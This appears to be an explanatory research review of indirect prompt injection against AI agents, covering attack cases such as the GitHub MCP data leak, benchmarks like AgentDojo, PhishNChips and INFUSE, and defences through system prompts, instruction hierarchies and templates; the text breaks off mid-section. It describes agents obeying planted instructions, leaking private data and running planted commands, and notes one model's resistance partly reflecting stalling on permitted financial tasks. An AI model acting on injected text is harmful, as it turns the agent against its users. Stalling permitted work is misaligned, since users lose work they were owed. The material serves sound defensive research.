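# Evaluating how deployed AI systems respond to malicious embedded inputs: the role of configuration and development workflow

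## How hidden instructions reach a deployed AI system

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker writes instructions into a web page, email, file or other text that the software will read while working for someone else, and the model acts on them. Most of the concern is about agents, in which a language model works in a loop, calling tools (a search function, an email client, a command line) and reading the results until it finishes a task. Hostile text can make an agent send files or run programs. Security researchers also call this agent hijacking.

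An attacker can plant instructions in material that an AI application later retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea and demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and purpose-built test applications. Earlier research had shown that users could talk a chatbot out of its instructions, but assumed that the user was the attacker. Planted instructions now appear on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses from the public web archive Common Crawl. Many came from site owners trying to deter scrapers, and only 13 of the 15,387 instances in the study's wider collection aimed to steal data.

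Whether an attack works depends on which model developers use, what standing instructions, tools and permissions they give it, and how their software assembles its input. A configuration is one complete set of these choices. The same model can leak private files in one configuration and be unable to reach them in another.

### One input for everything

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts how it continues. In a deployed system, several parties contribute to that sequence. The operator, the company that runs the system, supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before every conversation. The user adds a request. As the agent works, the software adds the emails, pages and files that its tools return. The software combines these parts using a fixed pattern called a prompt template, which usually puts markers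 between them to show which is which.

The markers are also tokens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the model process text from sources that deserve very different degrees of trust, and that no hard boundary in the architecture separates instructions from data. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this lack of separation as the latest form of an old computer security problem.

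Parameterized queries have largely solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a fragment of database code into a form field, and a careless program pastes it into a query, where it runs. A parameterized query fixes the structure of the query before adding the user's input, so the database cannot read that input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language has no such grammar. The same words, "Run the test suite", are an instruction when a user types them and data when they appear in a bug report as a step that the reporter took. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore advises builders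 to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its own authority for the outsider's benefit.

Model developers do train their models to respect the markers, so that system prompts take priority over user messages and tool results are treated as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models register the markers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to recognise which marker surrounded a passage. Every training passage appeared under every marker, so the probes could learn nothing from its wording. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the passages in which the model reasoned to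 itself scored 85% on the probe for "the model's own reasoning". With all markers removed, they scored 83%. With the entire conversation inside the markers for user text, they again scored 85% on that probe, and only 2% on the probe for user text. The model was relying on how the passages sounded rather than on their markers.

That is one conversation with one small model, although Ye and colleagues report similar results for other models and roles. More importantly, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time where they measured the most. In a separate test by the same researchers, however, plain injections succeeded in only 0 to 2% of attempts against most models. The researchers think the models recognise familiar attacks from training, which would help little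 against an unfamiliar one.

### The bug-report assistant

For example, a software company might run an AI assistant on a public project on a code-hosting site, where anyone with an account can file a bug report. The assistant reads each new report, labels it "crash" or "documentation", for instance, and posts a short reply. It has an access token, a string of characters the site checks to determine what the holder may do. Whoever set up the assistant issued a token for the company's whole account because that was quickest, so the assistant can also read the company's private code, which it never needs to do.

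Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how a malicious report in a public project can lead an agent to leak private data. The security firm connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the code-hosting site GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of attaching tools to models. It filed the malicious report in its own public demonstration project and asked the agent to look at the open reports. The agent then read the account's private projects and copied details from them, including the owner's salary, into a public code proposal. GitHub's server had no bug to patch, since every tool worked as designed. Invariant sells a scanner for this class of problem, and one successful run shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works, though the setup it exploited was an ordinary one.

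In his post on *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The bug-report assistant has all three. It needs to read strangers' text and post replies to do its job, but it does not need access to the private data.

A stranger to the company wrote the malicious report, which distinguishes this attack from a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break its provider's rules for the user's own ends, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually a victim who asked for something harmless. Some cases fall between the two. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instructions inside. The text arrives as the user's own message,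 although the attacker wrote it. If untrusted content means any text written by someone other than the operator or the user, the pasted passage is untrusted, but the software has no way to detect that.

People can also deceive an assistant without giving it instructions. Someone who exaggerates a trivial glitch to get a "crash" label is lying to the assistant, which then does its normal job with false information. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) treats such deception of web-browsing agents as a separate threat from prompt injection. The distinction is less clear when injected text asks only for a favourable judgement. A report that instructs the assistant to label it "crash" gets the same result as the lie, and a permission check would stop neither, because the assistant is meant to assign labels.

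### Five stages from report to harm

Suppose an attacker files a report that tells the assistant to fetch a private file and put the contents in its public comment. Several things must happen before this harms anyone, and two pieces of software besides the model affect whether they do. A tool wrapper is the code between the model and a tool that formats, filters or limits what passes between them. The harness is the software that runs the agent loop, holds the agent's permissions and executes its actions.

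| Stage | What happens to the malicious report | The developer choice that governs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text reaches the model | The assistant fetches the report, and its full text enters the model's input | Whose reports the assistant reads, and how much of each the tool wrapper passes on |
| The model follows it | The model asks for the private file | The model, the system prompt and the template |
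| The harness permits the action | The harness finds nothing in its rules against the request | The reach of the token, the list of tools, and whether a person must approve |
| The action runs | The site returns the file and the assistant posts the comment | Where actions execute, which network addresses they can reach, and any limit on their number |
| Harm results | The attacker reads the comment | Whether comments appear at once or wait for review, and how quickly staff can delete them and replace exposed passwords |

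*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks that use hidden instructions into seven stages borrowed from the study of malware. This framework suits long campaigns better than a single report.

Let p₁ to p₅ be the chance of each stage in the chain, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of harm is then p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. Suppose, with invented figures, that every report reaches the model, the model obeys one in five, the harness permits half of the resulting requests, the assistant completes 60% of those, and the attacker always sees the result. The chance of harm is 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1, or 6%. If the model obeyed only one report in fifty, the chance would fall to 0.6%, at least until the attacker rewrote the report. If the token could read only the public project, p₃ would be zero for this theft, regardless of the report's wording or the model's response.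 This is roughly why Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories (project stores) that it needs, and offers a rule that confines it to one repository per session. The firm also notes that requiring a person's approval for each call can lapse, because many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Researchers have measured some of these stages separately, and the results can differ a great deal. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A detector trained to spot injected text may correctly flag the malicious report every time without showing whether the model obeyed it. In *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that operate websites, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's task. *Meta-SecAlign*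 (2025) describes the benchmark's two success rates: an intermediate rate, for agents that turn to the attacker's task at any point, and an end-to-end rate, for agents that complete it. A gap between the two offers little reassurance, because it may reflect a lack of skill that a more capable model would presumably not have.

An assessor can also test access rules without running the model. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a system for restricting what browser agents may do, uses 12 scripts, one for each attacker goal that WASP sets on the code-hosting site GitLab. Each script performs the attacker's actions directly, as a completely hijacked agent would. Only the access rules can stop the script, so a pass doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

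### Attack success rate and utility

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the system carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes, and assessors measure it both with and without an attack.

An assessor might test the bug-report assistant on 50 ordinary reports and find that it labels 45 correctly, a utility without attack of 90%. The assessor then combines each report with each of four attacker goals, which gives 200 runs. In 30 of them the assistant does what the attacker wanted, an attack success rate of 15%. In 150 it labels the report correctly and does nothing else, so its utility under attack is 75%. In the remaining 20 it mislabels the report without doing what the attacker wanted. These runs still count as damage because the attack stopped the assistant from doing its job.

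According to *Meta-SecAlign*, an agent may carry out the malicious call and then finish the user's task in the same run. If the assistant also got the label right in 24 of the 30 hijacked runs, an assessor who ignored side effects would report a utility under attack of 174 in 200, or 87%, for the same behaviour. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both count such runs the same way.

Now suppose the developers make the assistant refuse any report that contains a command. The attack success rate drops to 2 in 200, or 1%, but the assistant now labels only 20 of the 50 ordinary reports, because bug reports often include commands for reproducing the fault. Switching the assistant off would reduce the attack success rate to zero. A weak model can also score well on security because it cannot complete the attacker's task any more than the user's.

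### AgentDojo

Many later studies measure these quantities in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an environment built for the purpose. It simulates a workplace with email, calendar and cloud storage, a team chat on Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has its own tools and a state, meaning the current contents of its inboxes, accounts and files. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill described in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Placeholders in the state mark where the attacker's text can go, for instance in the body of an email.

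AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The first version had 40 user and 6 injection tasks for the workplace, 21 and 5 for Slack, 20 and 7 for travel, and 16 and 9 for banking, for a total of 97 user tasks and 629 test cases. The set has since grown, and *Meta-SecAlign* used 949 pairs. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to see, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They count a run toward utility under attack only if it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects.

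Of the five stages, AgentDojo largely assumes arrival. It stores the tool calls that each user task requires, so researchers can place the injection where the agent will look. It then combines following, permission and execution into a single result based on the final state. One injected travel task required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o, the model the researchers examined most closely, often did one of these but never both, which counts as a failed attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo also runs the injection tasks as if the user had requested them, which helps show whether a model resisted an attack or was unable to carry it out.

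The score does not reflect how much harm a successful attack causes. In CAISI's extension of AgentDojo, sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient counts as one success, and so does copying out a user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

Results from AgentDojo also show why an attack success rate should be reported with a utility figure. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool result, and its false alarms substantially reduced utility. In a subtler case from *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had an attack success rate of zero under the default system prompt. Records of individual runs showed that it often put off financial actions when the user's request left details open, so some of its apparent resistance was inaction. The researchers switched to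 a system prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification, which reduced this inaction.

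## How the system prompt changes resistance

The lines that made Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to delay financial actions were in its system prompt. An operator can use the system prompt to give the model a persona and priorities, warn it about hostile text, and set rules for particular cases. The operator of the bug-report assistant might tell it that it is a friendly assistant for a software company, that quick replies matter more than complete ones, that reports may contain instructions from strangers, and that it must never open a file outside the public project.

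Anyone with access to the configuration can change these lines in a minute without modifying the model. Whether the change affects an attack depends partly on how much priority the model gives the operator's text relative to its other input.

### Instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's input to settle whose instruction the model should follow when two conflict. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the version that OpenAI now uses, which ranks system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. The system message belongs to the model provider, and an operator's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, go in the developer message. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that the ranking is trained into the model because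 constraints written in a prompt are neither stable nor guaranteed to hold against adversarial text in a tool result.

Guo and colleagues define the ranking formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from the i-th source, counting down from the highest. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

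Each source of instructions narrows the set of acceptable responses, but the model ignores instructions that would rule out every remaining response. Suppose the operator has forbidden the bug-report assistant to open files outside the public project, and a malicious report asks it to fetch a private file. No response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the report's request. If the operator wrote only that the assistant should label each report and post a short reply, the assistant could do both and also fetch the file. The rule, read literally, would then allow the request because it doesn't conflict with the operator's instructions. An operator who omits the file restriction is relying entirely on the model's general training to distrust tool results.

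To strengthen the ranking, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a reward. A higher-ranked message gave a simple instruction, such as to reply only in valid JSON (a data format) or to keep a PIN secret. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break that instruction, and revised them after seeing which ones worked. A short program checked whether each response followed the instruction. Averaged over 16 tests, the share of responses that followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed internal set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2.

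Training also changed how much extra prompt text helped. Guo and colleagues tested five common safeguards, including spelling out the hierarchy in the system prompt. Most of them made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. After training, the safeguards added little robustness and reduced general ability more, and some reduced both. An old warning may therefore stop helping when an operator upgrades to a better-trained model.

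### PhishNChips

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments on system prompts, although it concerns phishing rather than injection. Its benchmark, PhishNChips, consists of 2,000 synthetic emails, half phishing and half legitimate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the phishing emails around real malicious links from public threat feeds. Eleven models judged every email under ten prompt strategies, for a total of 220,000 judgements. For each email, the model answered 1 to proceed with the link or 0 to block it.

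Recall is the share of phishing emails that a model blocks, and the bypass rate is the share that it lets through, so the two add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that it blocks. Six of the ten strategies range from cautious to permissive. Averaged over the 11 models, they gave these results:

| Strategy | Gist of the system prompt | Bypass rate | False positive rate |
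| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security first | Protect the user from phishing, and err towards caution | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | Process the inbox efficiently, and tell safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Trust context | Colleagues routinely share documents, so keep work moving | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | Avoid blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% |
| Baseline | Decide whether the user should click | 43% | 23% |
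| Efficiency first | Work for a busy boss, and don't verify more than necessary | 55% | 26% |

System prompts did not always have the intended effect. Models blocked 36% of legitimate emails under the "helpful" prompt, which discourages blocking legitimate requests, compared with 23% under the plain baseline.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, varied the most between prompts. With the security-first prompt, it let through under 1% of phishing emails but also blocked about 83% of legitimate ones. With the efficiency-first prompt, it approved nearly all emails, including 97% of the phishing emails.

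Litvak argues that this 97-point spread is larger than the differences between models, citing a 37-point gap between the best and worst model. But the 37 points measure recall minus false positives, while the 97 points measure bypass alone. Average recall over the same six strategies ranged from 32.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 96.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap of 64 points, so both the prompt and the model had large effects.

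### Separating the system prompt from the user prompt

The six strategies also differ in their user prompts, the message that delivers each email. The "trust context" user prompt, for example, adds that the boss is waiting on something important. To separate the two influences, Litvak ran a 2 × 2 experiment, in which he set the system prompt and the user prompt independently to either a neutral or a security-minded wording. These are the recall figures for Gemini 3 Flash:

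| | Neutral user prompt | Security user prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the result when that factor changes, taken over the settings of the other factor. Recall averaged (98.5 + 85.7) / 2 = 92.1% with the security system prompt and (52.8 + 67.4) / 2 = 60.1% with the neutral one, so the main effect of the system prompt is +32.0 points. For the user prompt, the averages are (67.4 + 85.7) / 2 = 76.55% and (52.8 + 98.5) / 2 = 75.65%, so its main effect is +0.9 points.

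The wording of the user prompt matters, but its effect depends on the system prompt. With a neutral system prompt, security wording in the user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points, from 52.8 to 67.4. With a security system prompt, the same wording lowered recall by 12.8 points, from 98.5 to 85.7. The two changes nearly cancel when averaged. The interaction, the difference between the two effects, is −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4 points.

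Part of the interaction arises because recall cannot exceed 100%. Even if the bottom-right cell had reached 100%, the interaction would have been 1.5 − 14.6 = −13.1 points. The rest comes from an actual drop in recall when Litvak combined two cautious wordings, and he doesn't explain that drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model in the experiment, showed a similar pattern, with a system-prompt effect of +37.4 points, a user-prompt effect of +10.6 and an interaction of −30.7.

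Litvak reports only recall for the four cells. Recall also rises when a model blocks more of everything, so the +32.0 points may partly reflect more blocking overall rather than better phishing detection.

### A rule tuned to its benchmark

Litvak then looked for wording that would catch phishing without blocking so much legitimate email. He settled on a prompt that told the model to compare the domain of the sender's address with the domain of the link and base its verdict primarily on whether they match. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini reached 93.7% recall with a false positive rate of 3.8%, up from an average recall of 32.8% over the six earlier strategies.

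The false positive rate was so low partly because 98.4% of the legitimate emails in PhishNChips link to the sender's own domain. Plenty of real emails don't, such as one from a colleague sharing a document on a cloud service. Litvak generated 100 more synthetic legitimate emails whose links go to other domains, and with the same rule GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, blocked 89%, after blocking only 1.1% of the legitimate emails in the main set. Overfitting a prompt to a benchmark means tuning it to exploit regularities in the test set that are absent in real use, so the score improves more than the system does.

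The rule also relied on something the attacker controls. In 73 of the phishing emails, the sender's domain matched the link because the attacker used one domain for both. Average recall under the rule fell from 84.6% on the other phishing emails to 43.1% on these. With a variant that also told models to distrust the email's content, recall fell from 92.4% to 46.5%. With the baseline prompt, which doesn't mention domains, it rose from 54.9% to 81.2%. GPT-4o-mini's recall under the rule fell from 98.7% to 30.1%.

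The models had done what the prompt asked. Litvak searched for keywords in the 281 wrong verdicts that were long enough to show some reasoning and classed 98% as relying on the matching domains, but his keywords included loose phrases such as "no red flags". In about a tenth of the 281, the model had noticed something odd about the email but dismissed it because the domains matched. Qwen3 235B, a model from Alibaba, was barely affected, with recall of 97.1% on the other phishing emails and 94.5% on these. Litvak attributes this to the model still weighing other evidence even though the prompt gave priority to the domain check.

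Litvak next added a sentence allowing models to block a suspicious-looking email even if its domains matched. GPT-4o-mini's recall on the 73 emails recovered from 30.1% to 76.7%, and its false positive rate rose by 4.4 points to 8.2%. The same prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's recall from 63.0% to 95.9%, but it also raised the model's false positive rate by 65 points to 67.6%.

He also warns that narrow rules can damage models that are already good. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from an average of 94.6% under the six general strategies to 75.4% under the domain rule, and GPT-5.2's fell from 94.7% to 85.0%. I think he overstates the damage. The rule also cut the share of legitimate emails that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked from 81.2% to about 2.6%, so it made the model a worse detector only if false alarms don't matter. The loss of recall on emails with matching domains is the more serious problem.

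PhishNChips has other limits. Half of its emails are phishing, far more than in an ordinary inbox, and 73 emails leave a margin of error of 10 to 12 points on each model's recall. Litvak also retested the ten emails that had got past the improved prompt on all three of the models he picked for the purpose, and most got past it again. He takes this as evidence of a limit to what prompts can do, but emails chosen because they had already succeeded are likely to succeed again.

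### System prompts under real injection

The emails in PhishNChips are written to deceive a person into clicking and contain no instructions aimed at the model. The models have no tools and only return a verdict. The system prompt sets how suspicious they should be, and the email supplies the evidence. In an injection, the attacker uses embedded text to try to take control of the model's next action from the operator. A system prompt that has a large effect on phishing detection therefore won't necessarily have a large effect on resistance to injection.

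Experiments with real injections have sometimes found effects about as large, but the effects depend heavily on what the added text asks for. In several experiments, general warnings did little. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a browser or a whole computer and read hostile instructions from the screen. Adding a defensive passage to the system prompts of four combinations of model and agent software had no significant effect overall. Attack success fell on some websites with some models and rose on others.

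*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a general warning with an explicit policy. It tested coding agents on tasks that required them to use an attacker-controlled service, with malicious instructions hidden in the service's error messages. With a general security warning in the prompt, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. With a policy that restricted specific operations, the rates were 6.0% and 11.3%. The 89-point difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to the largest swing in PhishNChips. However, under the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 60.7% of legitimate tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%.

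The difference probably arises because a general warning requires the model to recognise an attack, which is hard when the malicious text looks like an ordinary error message. A ban on an operation only requires the model to recognise the operation. But the ban also applies when the user needs that operation, which is why performance on legitimate tasks fell.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026), an experiment on debugging agents, fits this explanation. Shah planted commands in cloud logs, the records that online services keep of their own activity, and ran 160 attacks on each of eight models under each of three prompt conditions. When the prompt told the agent to act on what it found, the models ran the planted command in anywhere from 0% of attacks (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta). When the prompt told the agent not to execute fixes, most models dropped to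 0%, but Llama still ran the command in 30.0% of attacks. The instruction worked by taking away part of the agent's job, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't need it to resist these commands.

Small changes in wording can also matter a good deal, at least on older models. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared five ways of explaining to an agent built on GPT-3.5 where the untrusted text began and ended. Attack success ranged from 21% to 95%. The best version gave the boundaries, told the agent to ignore any instructions between them, and restated the task. The attacks came in the user's own input, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the range may be a poor guide to how an agent running a current model would respond to a hostile web page.

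*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) added a guardrail to the prompt of a very small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The most effective family of attacks succeeded 50% of the time without the guardrail and 46% with it. Each figure comes from 24 samples and has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the experiment cannot show whether the guardrail helped.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that anti-injection instructions cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of tasks where agents were most vulnerable, although utility rose for some models and fell for others. None of these experiments tests as many prompts on as many models as PhishNChips does, so nobody yet knows how often a prompt that protects one model against injection fails on another.

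### What a warning can do

The case for adding a warning is mostly practical. A warning needs only a few lines of text and takes effect on the next request. Many operators rent a model through an online service and cannot retrain it, so the prompt is one of the few parts of the system they can change the same day they learn of an attack. The gains in resistance can also be large for a model with weak training, as they were for most of the safeguards on the original GPT-5-Mini.

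However, a warning works only if the model obeys it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says that even a bland system prompt should ideally override a conflicting instruction in a tool result, but that models can give the lower-ranked text more weight. *MELON* (2025) found that defences that add prompt text are lightweight but have limited effect against stronger attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that prompt injection is an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove. In the five-stage chain from report to harm, a warning lowers only the chance that the model follows the report, and none of the warnings above reliably reduced that chance to zero across models.

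Operators should also test a warning on legitimate tasks, using the model they will deploy, and test it again when the model changes. Of the wordings above, explicit bans have the strongest record and are the easiest to enforce outside the prompt. For example, an operator can replace the rule against opening private files with a limit on what the bug-report assistant's access token can read.

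## How templates mark and place untrusted text

A system prompt can tell the bug-report assistant to distrust instructions in reports, but the assistant still has to identify which part of its input is a report. That depends on the prompt template. The template's developer chooses which message carries the retrieved text, what marks its beginning and end, and what comes after it.

### Assembling the input for one report

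Suppose a new report arrives and the assistant has to label it. A typical agent template builds the input in this order:

1. The software writes the operator's standing instructions in a developer message.
2. It adds a user message with the request to label the newest report.
3. The model responds by calling the tool that fetches reports. The software records the call in a message with the assistant role, which holds the model's own earlier output.
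4. The software runs the tool and puts the report in a message with the tool role. It writes a label before the report, such as "start of file content", and a matching label after it.
5. Below the closing label, the software may add a reminder not to follow instructions in the text above. It then adds the marker that opens the model's next turn, and the model continues from there.

Many applications look up a relevant document before they contact the model, rather than through a tool call, and paste it into the user message, or even into the assistant or system message.

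The role of the message containing untrusted text can by itself change how often an attack succeeds. Estévez (2025), in *Where You Inject Matters*, put the same hostile passage into the background text that GPT-4o-mini used to answer a question. The passage was written to make the model leak the conversation through a link. Over 100 runs for each role, the attack succeeded 92% of the time in an assistant message, 86% in a system message and 52% in a user message. The difference between 92% and 86% could be chance, but the drop to 52% is too large for that.

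The system-message result fits the instruction hierarchy, because the template gave the attacker's words the operator's rank. The assistant-message result is harder to explain, since hierarchies usually rank the model's earlier output below the user's requests. Perhaps a model tends to continue with whatever it appears to have already said. Estévez tested one passage on one small model and left out the tool role, but the resulting advice to keep outside text in the user role is easy to follow. Estévez also suggests that model developers create a separate role for data and train their models to treat its contents as data.

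### Delimiting, datamarking and encoding

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced the term spotlighting for several ways to mark untrusted text without retraining the model. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between the two. Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout the document, so "app crashes on login" might become "app^crashes^on^login", and the system prompt explains the change. Encoding converts the whole document to another form, such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the text before using it.

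Delimiters mark only the edges of a document, so an instruction in the middle of a long report can be thousands of tokens from the nearest delimiter. Datamarking marks every part of the text, but this alters the text, which is a problem when an assistant must copy an error message or file path exactly. Encoding alters the text even more and suits only models that can decode it reliably.

The 2024 paper's example templates for delimiting and datamarking put the document in the system message. Estévez's results suggest that this was a poor place for the document, even if it was well marked.

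*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a later version that Google tested on email. The software inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of each message, and the system instruction included a warning. The researchers varied the design and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's words into different tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. Showing the model where the data was seems to have helped less. The protection therefore depends on how words split into tokens, and the researchers expected it to be weaker in some languages. The markers mostly preserved the quality of the email summaries.

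### The INFUSE comparison

A provenance tag is a delimiter that also names the source of the text, such as a file or a program's output. Nguyen and colleagues compared such tags with other defences in INFUSE.

INFUSE's 40 tasks include debugging, managing files and deploying software. Unlike the agents in AgentDojo, an INFUSE agent has only a command line in an isolated container, which it uses to read files, install packages and contact online services, one command per turn. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, with goals ranging from stealing credentials to installing malicious packages, and planted them in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Each attack ran only on tasks with a suitable place to hide it, which gave 26,220 undefended runs across 19 models.

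A judge model read each run and counted an attack as successful if the injected text changed what the agent did or decided, although human annotators found that it missed some cases. By this measure, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, compared with 15.4% for a program that looked for concrete traces, such as a changed credential. The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly reflects runs that hit a spending limit and ended early. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3% and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated planted instructions as a prerequisite and carried them out along with the user's task.

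Nguyen and colleagues compared the defences on five models, using 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks. The rates below for provenance delimiters and paraphrasing are calculated as the undefended rate minus the reported reduction.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 58.2% | |
| Anti-injection instructions | Puts the task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats the rule after every output | 14.3% | −43.9 |
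| Provenance delimiters | Labels each output with its source and adds a line against following instructions from untrusted data | 25.7% | −32.5 |
| Paraphrasing | Has the agent's own model rewrite each output as neutral facts, leaving code and file paths unchanged | 41.9% | −16.3 |
| Qwen Guard | Uses a separate classifier to replace suspicious outputs with a placeholder | 43.8% | −14.4 |
| Llama Guard | Does the same with a different classifier | 44.0% | −14.2 |

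Paraphrasing raised attack success for two of the five models, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. These increases are small, but the method is vulnerable because the model that rewrites the hostile text is also the one the text is meant to mislead. The two classifiers may have missed so many instructions hidden in files and program output because they were built to check the safety of chat conversations.

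The anti-injection instructions raised utility by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, presumably because an agent that ignores the attacker has more of its limited turns left for the user's task. They lowered utility by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. Provenance delimiters lowered utility by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini.

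The test does not show how much the delimiters contributed. The defence also adds a sentence of instruction after every output, although the researchers describe it as purely structural. The two defences with the largest reductions both repeat a rule immediately after the untrusted text, and that may matter more than the labels. Testing the labels alone and the sentence alone would separate the two effects.

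### Why the gains look larger than they are

Nguyen and colleagues chose the ten tasks because attacks on them often succeeded, reasoning that a defence can show its value only where attacks work. That makes sense for ranking defences, but it inflates the apparent gains. On the full benchmark, the same five models had an average attack success rate of about 25%, so no defence could have reduced it by more than 25 points. If the anti-injection instructions also removed three quarters of successful attacks on the full benchmark, the rate would fall from 25% to about 6%, a gain of 19 points rather than 44. Nobody has measured whether that proportion would hold, and the researchers warn against extrapolating from the subset.

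Selection can also inflate the starting attack success rate, because tasks where attacks succeeded partly by chance are more likely to be chosen. If the researchers reran the same tasks without any defence, the rate would probably drop a little.

For four of the five models in the comparison, the three defences that change the prompt or the text ran on only seven of the ten tasks. Attacks generally succeeded less often on the three missing tasks, so leaving them out probably did not make these defences look more effective. A more serious limit is that the attacks were fixed in advance and not revised to get past the delimiters or instructions.

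Delimiters did much less in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tested several defences on a small open-weight model. With delimiters, attack success stayed at 28% on AgentDojo, fell by 4 points and 1 point on two other benchmarks with short inputs, and fell from 98% to 96% on the paper's own benchmark of long documents. These results do not directly contradict those in INFUSE, because the model, the attacks and the wording all differ. But they mean an operator cannot assume that a delimiter which halves attack success in one system will have any effect in another.

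### Simulated tool results

Tool messages rank lowest in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, so a developer might put any untrusted text in a tool message, even when no tool has run. The software inserts a made-up call to a tool, perhaps one named for reading a document, and supplies the text as the tool's result. Most model providers already support tool calling.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tests this idea on seven models that judged other models' answers. The attacker wrote the answer being judged and wanted a favourable verdict. The judges marked answers to school maths problems as correct or incorrect in one task, scored answers from 1 to 10 in another, and chose the better of two answers in the third.

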